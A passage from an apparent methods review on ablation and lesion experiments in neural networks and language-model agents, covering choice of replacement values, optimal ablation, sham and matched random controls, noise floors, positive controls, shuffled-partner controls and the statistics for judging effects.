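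Resampling may not avoid the problem, because a real value can still form an unrealistic combination with everything else. If the finder can see its partner's bowl as well as read its hunger, a donor's hunger value can pair a full bowl with a starving partner, a combination the finder has never met. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the circle's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle.

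An unnatural value does no harm if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later components. For example, the threshold agent would go on helping if z were set to 100, far outside its range. In other cases, an unnatural value creates behaviour. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that separates two classes, A and B, and shifted B inputs by the average difference between the classes. The network then classified them as A, but for one of the two B inputs, this result came entirely from a unit that had been inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who saw only the output would have taken it as confirmation of how the network normally recognises A.

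### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, looked for a remedy that doesn't change the trained model. They distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing adds misinformation, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model into a state that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the information was worth.

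Optimal ablation holds the component at a constant, $a^*$, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step to reduce the damage. A constant carries no information about the current input, so deletion is complete. No other uninformative replacement can do less damage on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing.

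Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. By Li and Janson's definition, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the inserted zero. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

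For the threshold agent, any constant above 3 is optimal and causes no damage. This correctly shows that the decision uses no information from z, but it would mislead someone asking whether the agent can work without the pathway. An optimal constant can also hide a loss by matching the most common case. Suppose the finder's partner is hungry in 90 episodes out of 100. Holding the reading at 0.8 makes the finder pass food every time, which matches the intact finder in 90 episodes. Holding it at zero matches the intact finder in only 10. Optimal ablation therefore gives a small effect, even though the finder can no longer tell a hungry partner from a fed one.

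Li and Janson concede that the method doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since every available constant may misinform the model a little, and that the best constant may bring out a mechanism the model did not previously use for the task. They think the second problem is unlikely in complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity, but they don't test this.

### How far the choice changes the result

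The choice of replacement makes little difference in several recent language models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off five attention heads, units that move information between words, in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zero and by 36.3 points when they were replaced with their mean. General performance fell by 1 point in both cases.

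*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when to expect such agreement. It compared zero and mean lesions of units involved in grammar across seven models. The accuracy losses from the two lesions correlated at 0.988 or more in five models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models the average activations were already close to zero, so both lesions substituted nearly the same values and their agreement is not independent confirmation. In GPT-2 the averages often differed from zero, so Li and Janson, who used GPT-2, may have measured unusually large damage from zeroing.

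*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for lesions of weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. Replacing damaged weights with the overall average had almost the same effect as setting them to zero, because that average was tiny compared with the weights removed. Using row and column averages produced more variation in the generated text.

The choice of replacement can change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off the neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points with counterfactual values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than 1 point each time. All three results support the claim that these neurons specialise in language, but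 an estimate of how much the model relies on them could be wrong by a factor of three.

Tests of sufficiency depend far more on the choice of replacement than tests of necessity do. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a test that removed the components thought to produce a prediction gave 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. The opposite test kept those components and replaced everything else, and the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The spread is probably wide because nearly all the input to the kept components in this second test is replacement values.

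Components that hardly matter can even score well when they are kept and everything else is set to zero. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model that preserved about 70% of the full model's accuracy when everything else was zeroed. Removing the same heads reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The paper's explanation is that other heads may do the same work, or that zeroing the rest may have removed heads that were interfering.

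### Partial lesions and dose-response curves

An experimenter can also weaken a signal in stages. With $r$ for the replacement value and $\alpha$ for the dose, the agent receives

$$z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\, r$$

The agent is intact at α = 0, and the lesion is complete at α = 1. Plotting behaviour against α gives a dose-response curve.

When the experimenter moves the threshold agent's signal towards zero, with z spread evenly between 4 and 6, the agent helps in every episode up to a dose of 0.25, in half of them at 0.4, and in none from 0.5 onwards. The experimenter can infer a threshold of 3 from these results, because helping starts to fall once the dose passes 0.25, which reduces the weakest signal from 4 to 3. A complete lesion would give the same result whether the threshold was 3 or 0.1. If the experimenter moves the signal towards its average instead, helping stays at 100%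 at every dose.

Shrinking a signal towards zero doesn't remove its information until the dose reaches 1. At a dose of 0.6, the finder's readings of 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.32 and 0.04. Passing stops because both are below the 0.4 threshold, but a later component with a lower threshold could still tell the two partners apart. Adding increasing amounts of noise does destroy information gradually, so it tests how accurate the signal has to be, whereas shrinking tests how strong it has to be.

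Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ordinary lesions are doses too, though nobody chose them. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they located one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict, and moved them in steps from their own value $a(x)$ towards their value on the partner statement, $a(x')$. On this scale the dose of any replacement value $v$ is

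$$k = \frac{a(x) - v}{a(x) - a(x')}$$

At k = 1 the neuron takes the value it has for the partner statement, and at k = ½ it no longer favours either answer. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner. Zeroing it gives k = 5, a shift five times as large as the difference between true and false. If the two values are 5 and 1, zeroing gives k = 1.25. The same lesion setting therefore has a different relative strength for each pair of statements. Replacing the neuron's value with its mean puts it near the midpoint on average, but not for every pair.

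Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components responded. In 68 of the 81 they tested, the contribution to the verdict changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted to three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two held-back doses, depending on the model. A single complete lesion could not have distinguished a component that responds in proportion from one that responds only once the signal has gone. But the held-back doses lay between the fitted ones, so the result rules out a sudden jump more firmly than a gentle curve. The response levelled off beyond k = 1, so zeroing may often fall outside the range where the straight line applies.

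Graded damage can also give more repeatable results. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared the errors of damaged models with those of people with aphasia. The results varied with the choice of units, by 5.3% when the lesion added noise and by 23.6% when it set units to zero.

A dose-response curve also needs a measure that can keep changing as damage increases. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure, because the share of correct answers can't show further damage once it has reached its floor. The gap between the PASS and EAT scores in Sanyal's one-step task is continuous.

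### Matching the replacement to the claim

Replacing the signal with zero suits a test of the claim that an agent can't help without some signal on the pathway. The result is clear only if zero is a normal value for the components that receive it, as in Sanyal's agent. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero for claims of this kind and treats a large effect only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. The paper also reports that its mean lesions often hardly separated one group of heads from another. That is a weaker reason to prefer zero, because zero is the harsher lesion and may separate groups by doing more damage elsewhere.

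To show that the agent uses its partner's state, an experiment needs the shuffled-partner lesion, with results split by the real partner's state. Counterfactual ablation is better for a claim specifically about hunger, because a random donor episode differs in many ways besides hunger. Optimal ablation is the right test of how much the information is worth, again with results split by the partner's state. The discussion of shuffles covers how to choose the donor and what happens in agents that compare predicted futures.

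Random replacements add their own variation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore draws each random value once and uses it in both of the conditions it compares, so a difference between them can't come from different draws.

The experimenter should first check the signal's average. If it is near zero, a mean lesion is almost the same as a zero lesion. If it is far from zero, the experimenter should run both and report any disagreement, which may mean that the agent needs the signal's usual level but not its variation. The experimenter should also choose the main replacement in advance. With the threshold agent, an experimenter who chose afterwards could report either that the pathway is indispensable or that it does nothing.

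## What must a sham lesion match, and how much change counts as an effect?

Suppose an experimenter tests a trained version of the finder in 100 episodes with a hungry partner. The finder passes food in 90 episodes when intact, 86 after a sham lesion and 40 after a coupling-off lesion. The coupling-off lesion seems to have stopped about half of the helping. But the sham should have changed nothing, so the experimenter has to explain why helping fell by four episodes after it. The experimenter also has to show that the further drop of 46 came from damage to this pathway rather than damage in general.

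### Three controls called a sham

Researchers use the word "sham" for three different controls, and each rules out a different explanation of a loss.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham lesion | Runs the lesion code, which writes the pathway's own value back | The code disturbs the agent in some other way |
| Repeat of the intact agent | Runs the agent again without the lesion code | Results differ this much between runs anyway |
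| Matched random lesion | Damages an equal amount of the agent elsewhere | Any damage of this size would do the same |

Interpreting the sham's loss of four episodes requires repeat runs of the intact finder. If the repeats range from 85 to 93, the loss is probably due to chance. If every repeat gives exactly 90, the lesion code caused the loss.

*Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known lesion of a trained navigation agent. The agent learned to find an unmarked goal in a square arena, and some of its units came to resemble grid cells, nerve cells that fire at regularly spaced places as a mammal moves about. When the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and stored the activity of 256 units as a memory of the place. The program then moved it elsewhere to find its way back. Over 100 episodes,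 the agent averaged 126.1 points with the most grid-like quarter of the stored units silenced, and 152.5 with a random quarter silenced, a control the paper calls a sham lesion.

Banino and colleagues call the random lesion a sham, but it silenced 64 units, whereas the sham rats described earlier lost no brain tissue to a toxin. The 26.4-point difference shows that the grid-like units mattered more than other units, but not how much either lesion reduced performance compared with an intact agent.

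### What a matched random lesion should match

The number of units is the easiest property to match. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) searched ten language models for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words. Removing the most selective 0.125% of units, about 164 in a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 (the difference divided by the standard deviation). Removing the same number of random units had an effect size of 0.1. When 1% of units were removed, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish if those units were language-selective, but almost always gave the usual ending if they were random.

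This is good evidence that the selected units matter more than units picked at random. But AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units from all the remaining units in the model, without matching them by layer. The selected units might have been in layers where any damage greatly impairs the model.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) removes that explanation by matching the number of disabled neurons in each layer. Disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the model's predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%.

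Most units in a random set may do little on the task, so a targeted lesion can easily do more harm than a random one. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) added a stricter control by comparing lesions of two selected sets, one that responded to grammars built on nested phrases and one that responded to artificial grammars built on word order. Overall, each lesion impaired performance on its own kind of grammar more than the other lesion did, though Llama-2 and the smallest Qwen-2 model did not show this selectivity.

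Activity level matters because setting a silent unit to zero changes nothing. Grid-like units are active in several separate patches of the arena, so Banino and colleagues ran a second control that silenced 64 units with a similar number of patches but without the regular spacing. The agent scored 151.7, almost the same as after the random lesion, so patchy activity alone doesn't explain why silencing the grid-like units lowered the score more. This control also excluded every unit that met their criterion for being grid-like, whereas their methods say the random lesion silenced a random quarter of units and excluded only strongly directional ones.

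Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, show how much such controls can change a conclusion. They looked for units involved in mathematics and in theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. They zeroed the 1% of units that ranked highest on the localising test, the 1% with the lowest activation, or a random 1%, with 15 random draws per model. Zeroing the top-ranked units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than zeroing either of the other groups. Zeroing units picked with mathematics problems also impaired theory of mind more than zeroing units picked with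 theory-of-mind stories. If Jamaa and colleagues had compared the lesioned models only with intact ones, they could have credited any fall in performance to theory-of-mind units.

The result for the least active units may be less strange than it looks. Units of this kind can have negative values. If "lowest" included strongly negative ones, zeroing them would have been a large change, so the experimenter should also match how far each lesion moves the network's state:

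$$\text{size of change} = \sqrt{\sum_i (\tilde z_i - z_i)^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is unit $i$'s value and $\tilde z_i$ is its replacement. Zeroing 64 units gives a size of 40 if each unit has a value of 5, but only 4 if each has a value of 0.5.

The problem is worse when an experimenter deletes a direction in a network's activity and uses random directions as the control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries 1/4,096 of the squared activity on average, or about 0.02%. If the tested direction carries 5%, deleting it removes about 200 times as much, and the random deletion will look harmless whatever the tested direction does. The experimenter can scale up the random change until it is as large as the tested one, or choose control directions that carry as much activity as the tested direction.

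A control lesion should match the real one in everything except the property under test. If the control units responded to the partner's hunger as strongly as the tested units, both lesions would remove the same information, and equal effects would not be evidence against the pathway.

Random damage usually lowers performance too, so a targeted lesion's effect should be compared with the measured drop from random damage, not with zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, removing the 1% of units most involved in grammar lowered performance by an average of 7.61% across seven models, while removing a random 1% lowered it by 1.68%. More than a fifth of the loss might therefore have occurred whichever 1% was removed.

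A targeted lesion can do less harm overall than a random one and still have a specific effect. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) removed ten units that seemed to gather context over long stretches of text. Averaged over all words, this lowered the probability of the correct next word less than removing ten random units from the same layer did, but it lowered the probability more for the last word of a sentence.

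One random set isn't enough, because it may happen to include an important unit or miss them all. If the tested set were no different from a random one, it would do more harm than all $k$ random sets with probability $1/(k+1)$. With three random sets, this is 1 in 4, so even a clear difference in a single model is weak evidence. With 19, it is 1 in 20. AlKhamissi and colleagues used only three random sets per model but tested ten models, which makes the overall pattern much harder to attribute to chance.

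### The noise floor

Agents built on language models seldom behave exactly the same way twice, even at temperature zero, which is meant to make the model choose its most probable next word every time. The difference between runs when nothing has been changed is the noise floor, and a change after a lesion needs explaining only if it is larger than this.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured it on a benchmark in which an agent handles a shop's customer service and a second language model plays the customer. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both parts. The study was designed to compare two ways of passing on failures from one attempt to the next. The "pull" method adds a summary of earlier failures to the agent's instructions, and the "intercept" method adds a warning when the agent repeats a call that had failed. A third arm passed on no information about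 failures. Each arm attempted the same 100 tasks twice.

On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to pass on, so the sharing code ran, found nothing and left the agent's input unchanged. This makes the first attempt a sham in the strict sense. Yet pull solved 18 more tasks than intercept. Pull alone solved 27 tasks, intercept alone solved 9, and the two had the same outcome on the other 64. The difference was statistically significant even after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.012), and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy at first suspected that pull's code had a small real effect. When they repeated the whole experiment, pull solved three fewer tasks than intercept, and they withdrew the explanation.

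Comparing intercept with no sharing was cleaner because neither arm changed the agent's input. The no-sharing arm solved ten more tasks than the intercept arm in one experiment, and the two arms tied in the other. Over both experiments, the gap was 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12.

If tasks vary independently, a corrected p-value of 0.012 should turn up by chance at most about once in 80 such experiments. This result may have been one of those chance findings, or something may have shifted the whole run, such as a change in the service that hosts the model. Repeating the complete experiment exposed the problem, but adding more tasks to the original run would not have exposed a shift that affected all of it.

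Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also repeated each arm on 30 tasks and found gaps of no more than 3.3 points between runs, which they take as a limit on the randomness of the model service. This limit is unreliable because three small gaps could easily occur by chance. If 30% of outcomes changed between runs, roughly as they did between the arms, the gap on 30 tasks would have a standard deviation of 10 points.

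They then listed ten published gains from multi-agent systems. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of the interval for the clean comparison, and another was between 12 and 15. This doesn't show that the gains were false, because the original studies used other models, tasks and measures. The floor also varied between settings. With the same model on airline tasks, the gaps were about zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the shop tasks, they ranged from 3.3 to 20 points, though with only 30 tasks each. An experimenter who lesions a language-model agent therefore has to measure the floor for that agent and that task.

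### Positive controls

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a pathway because of a test that couldn't have detected its effect. A positive control guards against this by including a case where the effect should appear. For a lesion test, this could be an agent with a pathway that the experimenter built in and knows the agent needs. If lesioning that pathway doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the test doesn't work.

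Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses a positive control to study whether language-model agents gain from talking to one another. The paper first proves that messages can't add information about an answer if every agent already has the same evidence. On shared exam questions, five copies of the model llama3.1:8b reached 56.7% accuracy when they debated, and 55.0% when each message came from a debate about another question. No agent had private evidence to send on these questions, so the similar scores don't show that agents ignore what their partners write.

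The positive control is a hidden-profile task, in which the group as a whole has enough evidence to identify the right answer but no single member does. Each of five agents sees four shared criteria that favour a wrong candidate, the decoy, plus two of the six criteria that favour the right one. Guessing among the four candidates would be correct 25% of the time. A single copy of the model given all the criteria chose correctly in 92.5% of 200 items, so the model can solve the task when it has the full evidence.

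When the evidence was split between agents, they mostly failed to share it. All the agents mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of items. Five agents who voted without talking were right in 7.7% of items, debating agents in 18.2%, and agents who received messages from other items in 24.8%. The mismatched messages may have helped by breaking up agreement on the decoy. When an agent's four peers all named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time with mismatched messages. The agents with mismatched messages also used 48% more tokens (pieces of text) than the debating agents, so the two conditions were not well matched.

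The full-evidence condition worked as a positive control for the task, but the split version didn't work as a positive control for communication. These agents hardly pooled their evidence, so the experiment can't show how large the gap between real and mismatched messages would be for agents that did. It does rule out the explanation that the model scored poorly because it couldn't combine the criteria.

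### What follows from 90, 86 and 40

The sham and the coupling-off lesion both run the lesion code, so the difference between them, 86 − 40 = 46 points, isolates the pathway. The 50-point difference between the intact agent and the lesion also includes any effect of the procedure itself. If a matched random lesion left the finder passing food in 75 episodes, then 11 of the 46 points could reflect general damage, and 35 would be specific to the pathway.

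If each condition used its own 100 episodes, the 95% interval would be 46 ± 12 points for the pathway and 4 ± 9 for the procedure. An experimenter can do better by running copies of the finder through the same episodes, with the same starting states and random numbers, and comparing them pair by pair. Let $b$ be the number of episodes in which only the intact finder passes food, $c$ the number in which only the sham finder does, and $n$ the total. The difference and its standard error are

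$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose $b$ = 5 and $c$ = 1, and the two finders do the same thing in the other 94 episodes. The difference is still 4 points, but the standard error is 2.4 and the interval runs from about −0.7 to 8.7. Pairing roughly halves the interval's width, because episodes that are hard or easy for both finders no longer add noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain on their benchmark requires 249 paired tasks, or 388 tasks per arm without pairing.

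The interval includes zero, so the sham did not change behaviour significantly. But the interval also includes a loss of 8 points, so the experimenter can't report that the sham had no effect. To support "no change", they need an equivalence test. Before the experiment, they choose a margin, the largest change they would regard as negligible. They then check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between minus and plus the margin, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.

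The 90% interval is about 0 to 8 points, so the sham passes with a margin of 10 points and fails with a margin of 5. If the rates stayed the same, it would take about 1,600 episodes to pass at 5. These figures are approximate because only six episodes differed. A margin of 10 is defensible when the pathway's effect is 46 points, since a procedural loss of 10 couldn't account for it, but the same margin would be useless if the effect were only 6.

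For a program without chance events, such as Sanyal's, none of this is needed, because the noise floor is zero.

A result can also be far outside the noise and still be small. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) silenced each of a network's 1,300 units in turn and compared every effect with the spread of all 1,300. Silencing one unit lowered accuracy on a grammar task only from 98% to 95%, but this was 30 standard deviations below the average because most single units hardly matter. On a related condition, silencing the same unit lowered accuracy much further, from 94% to 75%, yet this was 27 standard deviations below the average. The change in accuracy shows how much the network needs a unit, which the number of standard deviations can't show because it measures how unusual the unit is.

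### How many agents are there?

The intervals for the finder apply to only one trained agent. More episodes would narrow them, but would not show whether another agent, trained the same way from different random starting weights, would depend on the same pathway. For a claim about agents trained this way, each agent counts as one observation, however many episodes it runs.

Suppose the experimenter trains five finders and runs 100 episodes per condition on each. The sham-minus-lesion differences are 46, 58, 50, 42 and 4 points, an average of 40. The interval around that average is about 35 to 45 if the 500 episodes are treated as independent, but about 14 to 66 if the five agents are treated as the observations. The wider interval is more appropriate because the fifth agent hardly needed the pathway, and five agents are too few to show how common such agents are.

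Banino and colleagues ran their lesions on a single agent, chosen for its performance. They report an effect size of 0.38 with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.42, which seems too narrow even for that agent. With 100 episodes per lesion, the formula in their methods gives about 0.10 to 0.66. It gives the reported interval only if its largest term is left out. The corrected interval still excludes zero, so the grid-like units probably did matter more in this agent, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

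A standard formula shows how much repeated runs are worth. If $n$ runs come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same group, the number of independent observations they amount to is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

A modest correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 500 episodes from five finders to the equivalent of about 46 independent ones. Identical runs of a deterministic program have a correlation of 1, so Sanyal's 64 reruns of the food-sharing agent count as 64 / (1 + 63) = 1 observation. The other 63 must match the first unless the program contains some stray source of randomness, so the reruns are useful only for detecting such randomness. To learn more about the agent, the experimenter would have to vary something, for example by starting it from 64 different combinations of its own hunger and its partner's.

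## How is a shuffled-partner control built, and when does it mislead?

An experimenter can build a shuffled-partner lesion by collecting the partner-distress readings from 100 episodes and shuffling them across those episodes. The pathway still carries the same 100 readings, so their distribution is unchanged, but they no longer match the agent's actual partners.

Experimenters don't always reassign real readings one for one, so the "wrong partner" may be a single arbitrary value, a donor that happens to be just as hungry, or a recording that doesn't change when the agent acts. The same agent can behave quite differently with each of these substitutes.

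### Ten partners, five of them distressed

Suppose an agent has ten partners, five of them distressed, and helps any partner whose signal reads "distressed". The intact agent helps only those five. The experimenter then reassigns the signals so that each is used once and no partner keeps their own.

A distressed partner's donor comes from the other nine partners, four of whom are distressed, so the agent helps a distressed partner 4/9 of the time. For a partner who isn't distressed, five of the other nine are, so the agent helps 5/9 of the time. The expected total is

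$$5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} + 5 \times \tfrac{5}{9} = 5$$

Total helping stays at one half because the shuffle keeps all five "distressed" signals. But targeting, the rate of helping distressed partners minus the rate of helping the others, falls from 1 to 4/9 − 5/9 = −1/9.

The result is slightly below zero because the ban on self-assignment removes each partner's own signal from its pool of donors. With $n$ partners, half of them distressed, targeting is $-1/(n-1)$. That is negligible for 100 episodes, but with two partners it is $-1$, because the shuffle swaps their signals and the agent always helps the wrong one.

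Without the ban, each of the $n$ signals has a $1/n$ chance of staying where it was, so a random permutation leaves one in place on average, whatever the size of the pool. That one signal would be a tenth of the supposedly shuffled cases in a pool of ten, but would hardly matter in a pool of a thousand.

| Rule for choosing the donor | Distressed partners helped, of 5 | Other partners helped, of 5 | Targeting |
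|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffle (intact) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Random, own signal allowed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Random, own signal forbidden | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.11 |
| Donor always in the same state | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Donor always in the opposite state | 0 | 5 | −1 |

An experimenter could describe any of the last four rows as a shuffled-partner control. Choosing donors in the same state can test whether the agent needs anything else from the signal, such as a clue to the partner's identity, but not whether it needs the information about distress.

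Even random donors often match by luck. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* discusses this problem in a trial of educational games, where some learners received support adapted to their own needs and others received the support given to a matched counterpart. That support could still suit the learner, and the paper distinguishes such "tailored" support from support that didn't fit. An experimenter can split the results of a shuffle the same way. In the ten-partner example, the agent always helps a distressed partner whose donor is distressed and never helps one whose donor isn't, which is much clearer evidence than an average helping rate of 4/9.

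Chance matches are more common when partners are alike. If nine of the ten partners were distressed, the agent would still help each distressed partner 8/9 of the time after the shuffle. The drop would be small because the donors vary so little, even though the agent depends completely on the signal.

### Partners, episodes or time steps

The donor reading can come from a different partner at the same moment, the same partner in another episode, or another time in the same episode. Shuffling time steps within an episode preserves the average reading, so an agent that responds to how hungry its partner has been overall could still help the right partners.

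*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a time-matched shuffle across episodes. An agent normally receives feedback about the message it has just sent. In the control, the feedback instead carries a message that the same agent sent at the same step of another episode. The substitute still comes from the agent's own vocabulary and the right stage of an episode, so the control removes only the connection between the feedback and the current message.

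Matching by time also preserves the signal's information about elapsed time. If every partner gets steadily hungrier from the start of an episode, a donor's reading at step ten is as high as the real one, and the finder will pass food at the same moment as before. This would show that the finder needs only the elapsed time from the signal, but it might still be using the pathway to track time.

Experimenters must also choose between keeping a donor's whole sequence and drawing a new donor at every step. Real hunger changes slowly, but a signal drawn from a new donor at every step would jump between high and low readings. If a finder averages its readings over many steps, that average would be about the same in every episode, and the shuffle would act as a mean lesion.

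### A shuffle of what agents remember

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, shuffled the records that agents kept about one another. Six copies of a language model answered questions that required two passages of evidence. Each agent saw one passage, and the same two agents always held the evidence while the other four held irrelevant passages. In each of three rounds, every agent read one answer from the previous round, either a peer's or its own, and revised its answer. A selection program chose which answer each agent read. For each pair of agents, it used a record of how well such readings had turned out.

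After 40 questions, Chu and colleagues ran a second set of 40 from three starting points: empty records (cold), the saved records (warm), and the saved records attached to the wrong agents (shuffled). The shuffle kept each agent's record about itself in place and moved each of its other five records to a different peer.

Over 12 repetitions, the agents had 144 records about evidence holders. After the shuffle, 47 of these (32.6%) were still attached to an evidence holder. Of those 47, 24 were records that agents held about themselves, which the shuffle never moved, and 23 had moved from one evidence holder to the other. Chu and colleagues therefore describe the control as a partial disruption.

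We can predict this figure from the design. An agent without evidence has two evidence holders among its five peers, and its record about one has a 1 in 4 chance of moving to the other. There were 96 such records, so we would expect 24 to move to the other holder, and 23 did. An agent with evidence has only one other evidence holder among its peers, so its record about that holder had to move to a peer without evidence.

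A share of 32.6% is also close to what chance alone would give, since two of the six agents hold evidence. But the total combines records about the agents themselves, which were all still right, with records about peers, which tended to be wrong. Of the 120 records about other evidence holders, 23 (19%) ended up attached to an evidence holder, compared with 97 (40%) of the 240 about peers without evidence. This is the gap between 4/9 and 5/9 again, but wider because each pool had only five records. The shuffled memory therefore pointed slightly away from the peers worth reading, rather than merely lacking information about which ones they were.

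The outcome measure was regret, the reward agents lost by not reading the answers that turned out to be most useful. With Qwen3-32B, regret was lower with warm records than with shuffled ones by 7.4% of the cold value (95% interval 2.5% to 12.3%). Regret was almost identical with shuffled and empty records, at 53.30 and 53.31. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the gap between warm and shuffled was 4.7%, and its interval included zero. Neither model's final answers were clearly more accurate with warm records than with shuffled ones. All the agents kept learning during the second set, so those with shuffled records could correct them. The comparison therefore measures the harm from starting with wrong records and may understate the harm from records that stay wrong.

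Chu and colleagues suggest a stricter version that clears each agent's records about itself and moves every record about an evidence holder to a peer without evidence. That would remove the leftover matches, but it would also make the memory systematically misleading, like the opposite-state donors in the table. Agents might then do worse than agents with no memory, so the experimenter would still need the cold condition to separate the harm of false information from the loss of true information.

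### What did Sanyal's finder receive?

In Sanyal's food-sharing experiment, the shuffled-partner lesion reduced the rate of helping from 1 to 0. Any substitute that stays fixed while the planner compares its options would have this effect. The other possibility is that the planner predicts how food would change the substitute, but the substitute's energy was too high to prompt helping. In the one-step task, the partner starts with an energy of 0.20 and ends with 0.44 if it gets the food or 0.19 if it doesn't, so the food is worth 0.25. A substitute of 0.20 would leave the planner's predictions unchanged, and the finder should still pass the food. A substitute at or above the set level would have no distress to relieve, so the lesion would act like coupling-off.

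The bare score from the earlier section gives a rough boundary between the two. Passing becomes worthwhile when λ times the partner's relief exceeds the finder's own loss. Since the switch comes at λ = 0.91 with a relief of 0.25, the loss is about 0.91 × 0.25 = 0.23. At the tested λ of 0.95, the predicted relief must therefore be at least

$$\frac{0.91 \times 0.25}{0.95} \approx 0.24$$

That is nearly the full value of the food. If the set level were 0.7, only substitutes below about 0.46 would preserve helping. Sanyal's full score doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the finder is so close to the point where it stops passing that even a moderately hungry substitute could stop it.

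Sanyal describes the substitute only as an incorrect partner-energy signal and doesn't give its value. The value can't have come from another run of the same task, because the task has no chance events and its default partner always starts at 0.20, so the "wrong" reading would have equalled the right one. In the corridor task, the shuffle and the coupling-off lesion had the same outcome, with the partner ending at 0.02 instead of 0.27. This is consistent with the shuffle being a second coupling-off lesion.

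We can't conclude from the fall from 1 to 0 that the finder needs its own partner's signal unless we know what it received instead. Researchers who use a shuffle should report the substituted values, how often they match the real partner's state, and whether the planner updates them when it predicts the results of an action.

### A small effect when the truth is known

A shuffle that barely changes behaviour is also easy to misread. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this using simulated participants with a known decision rule, to compare a shuffle's effect on a model of their behaviour with its effect on the rule itself.

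The participants played bandit games, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. In the "restless" task, the average payoffs of four options drifted over 200 choices. Participants kept a running estimate of each option's value, chose the option with the highest estimate 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. In the "spatial" task, participants made 20 choices on each of eight maps, each a grid of 25 squares, where neighbouring squares paid similar amounts. Xie varied a weight $w$ from 0 to 1 to set how much choices depended on rewards rather than on a habit, such as repeating the last choice or staying near the last square. At $w$ = 1, choices depended only on rewards.

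Xie then trained three kinds of neural network to predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards: a GRU (a small network with a recurrent memory), a Transformer (the design used in language models) and a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA.

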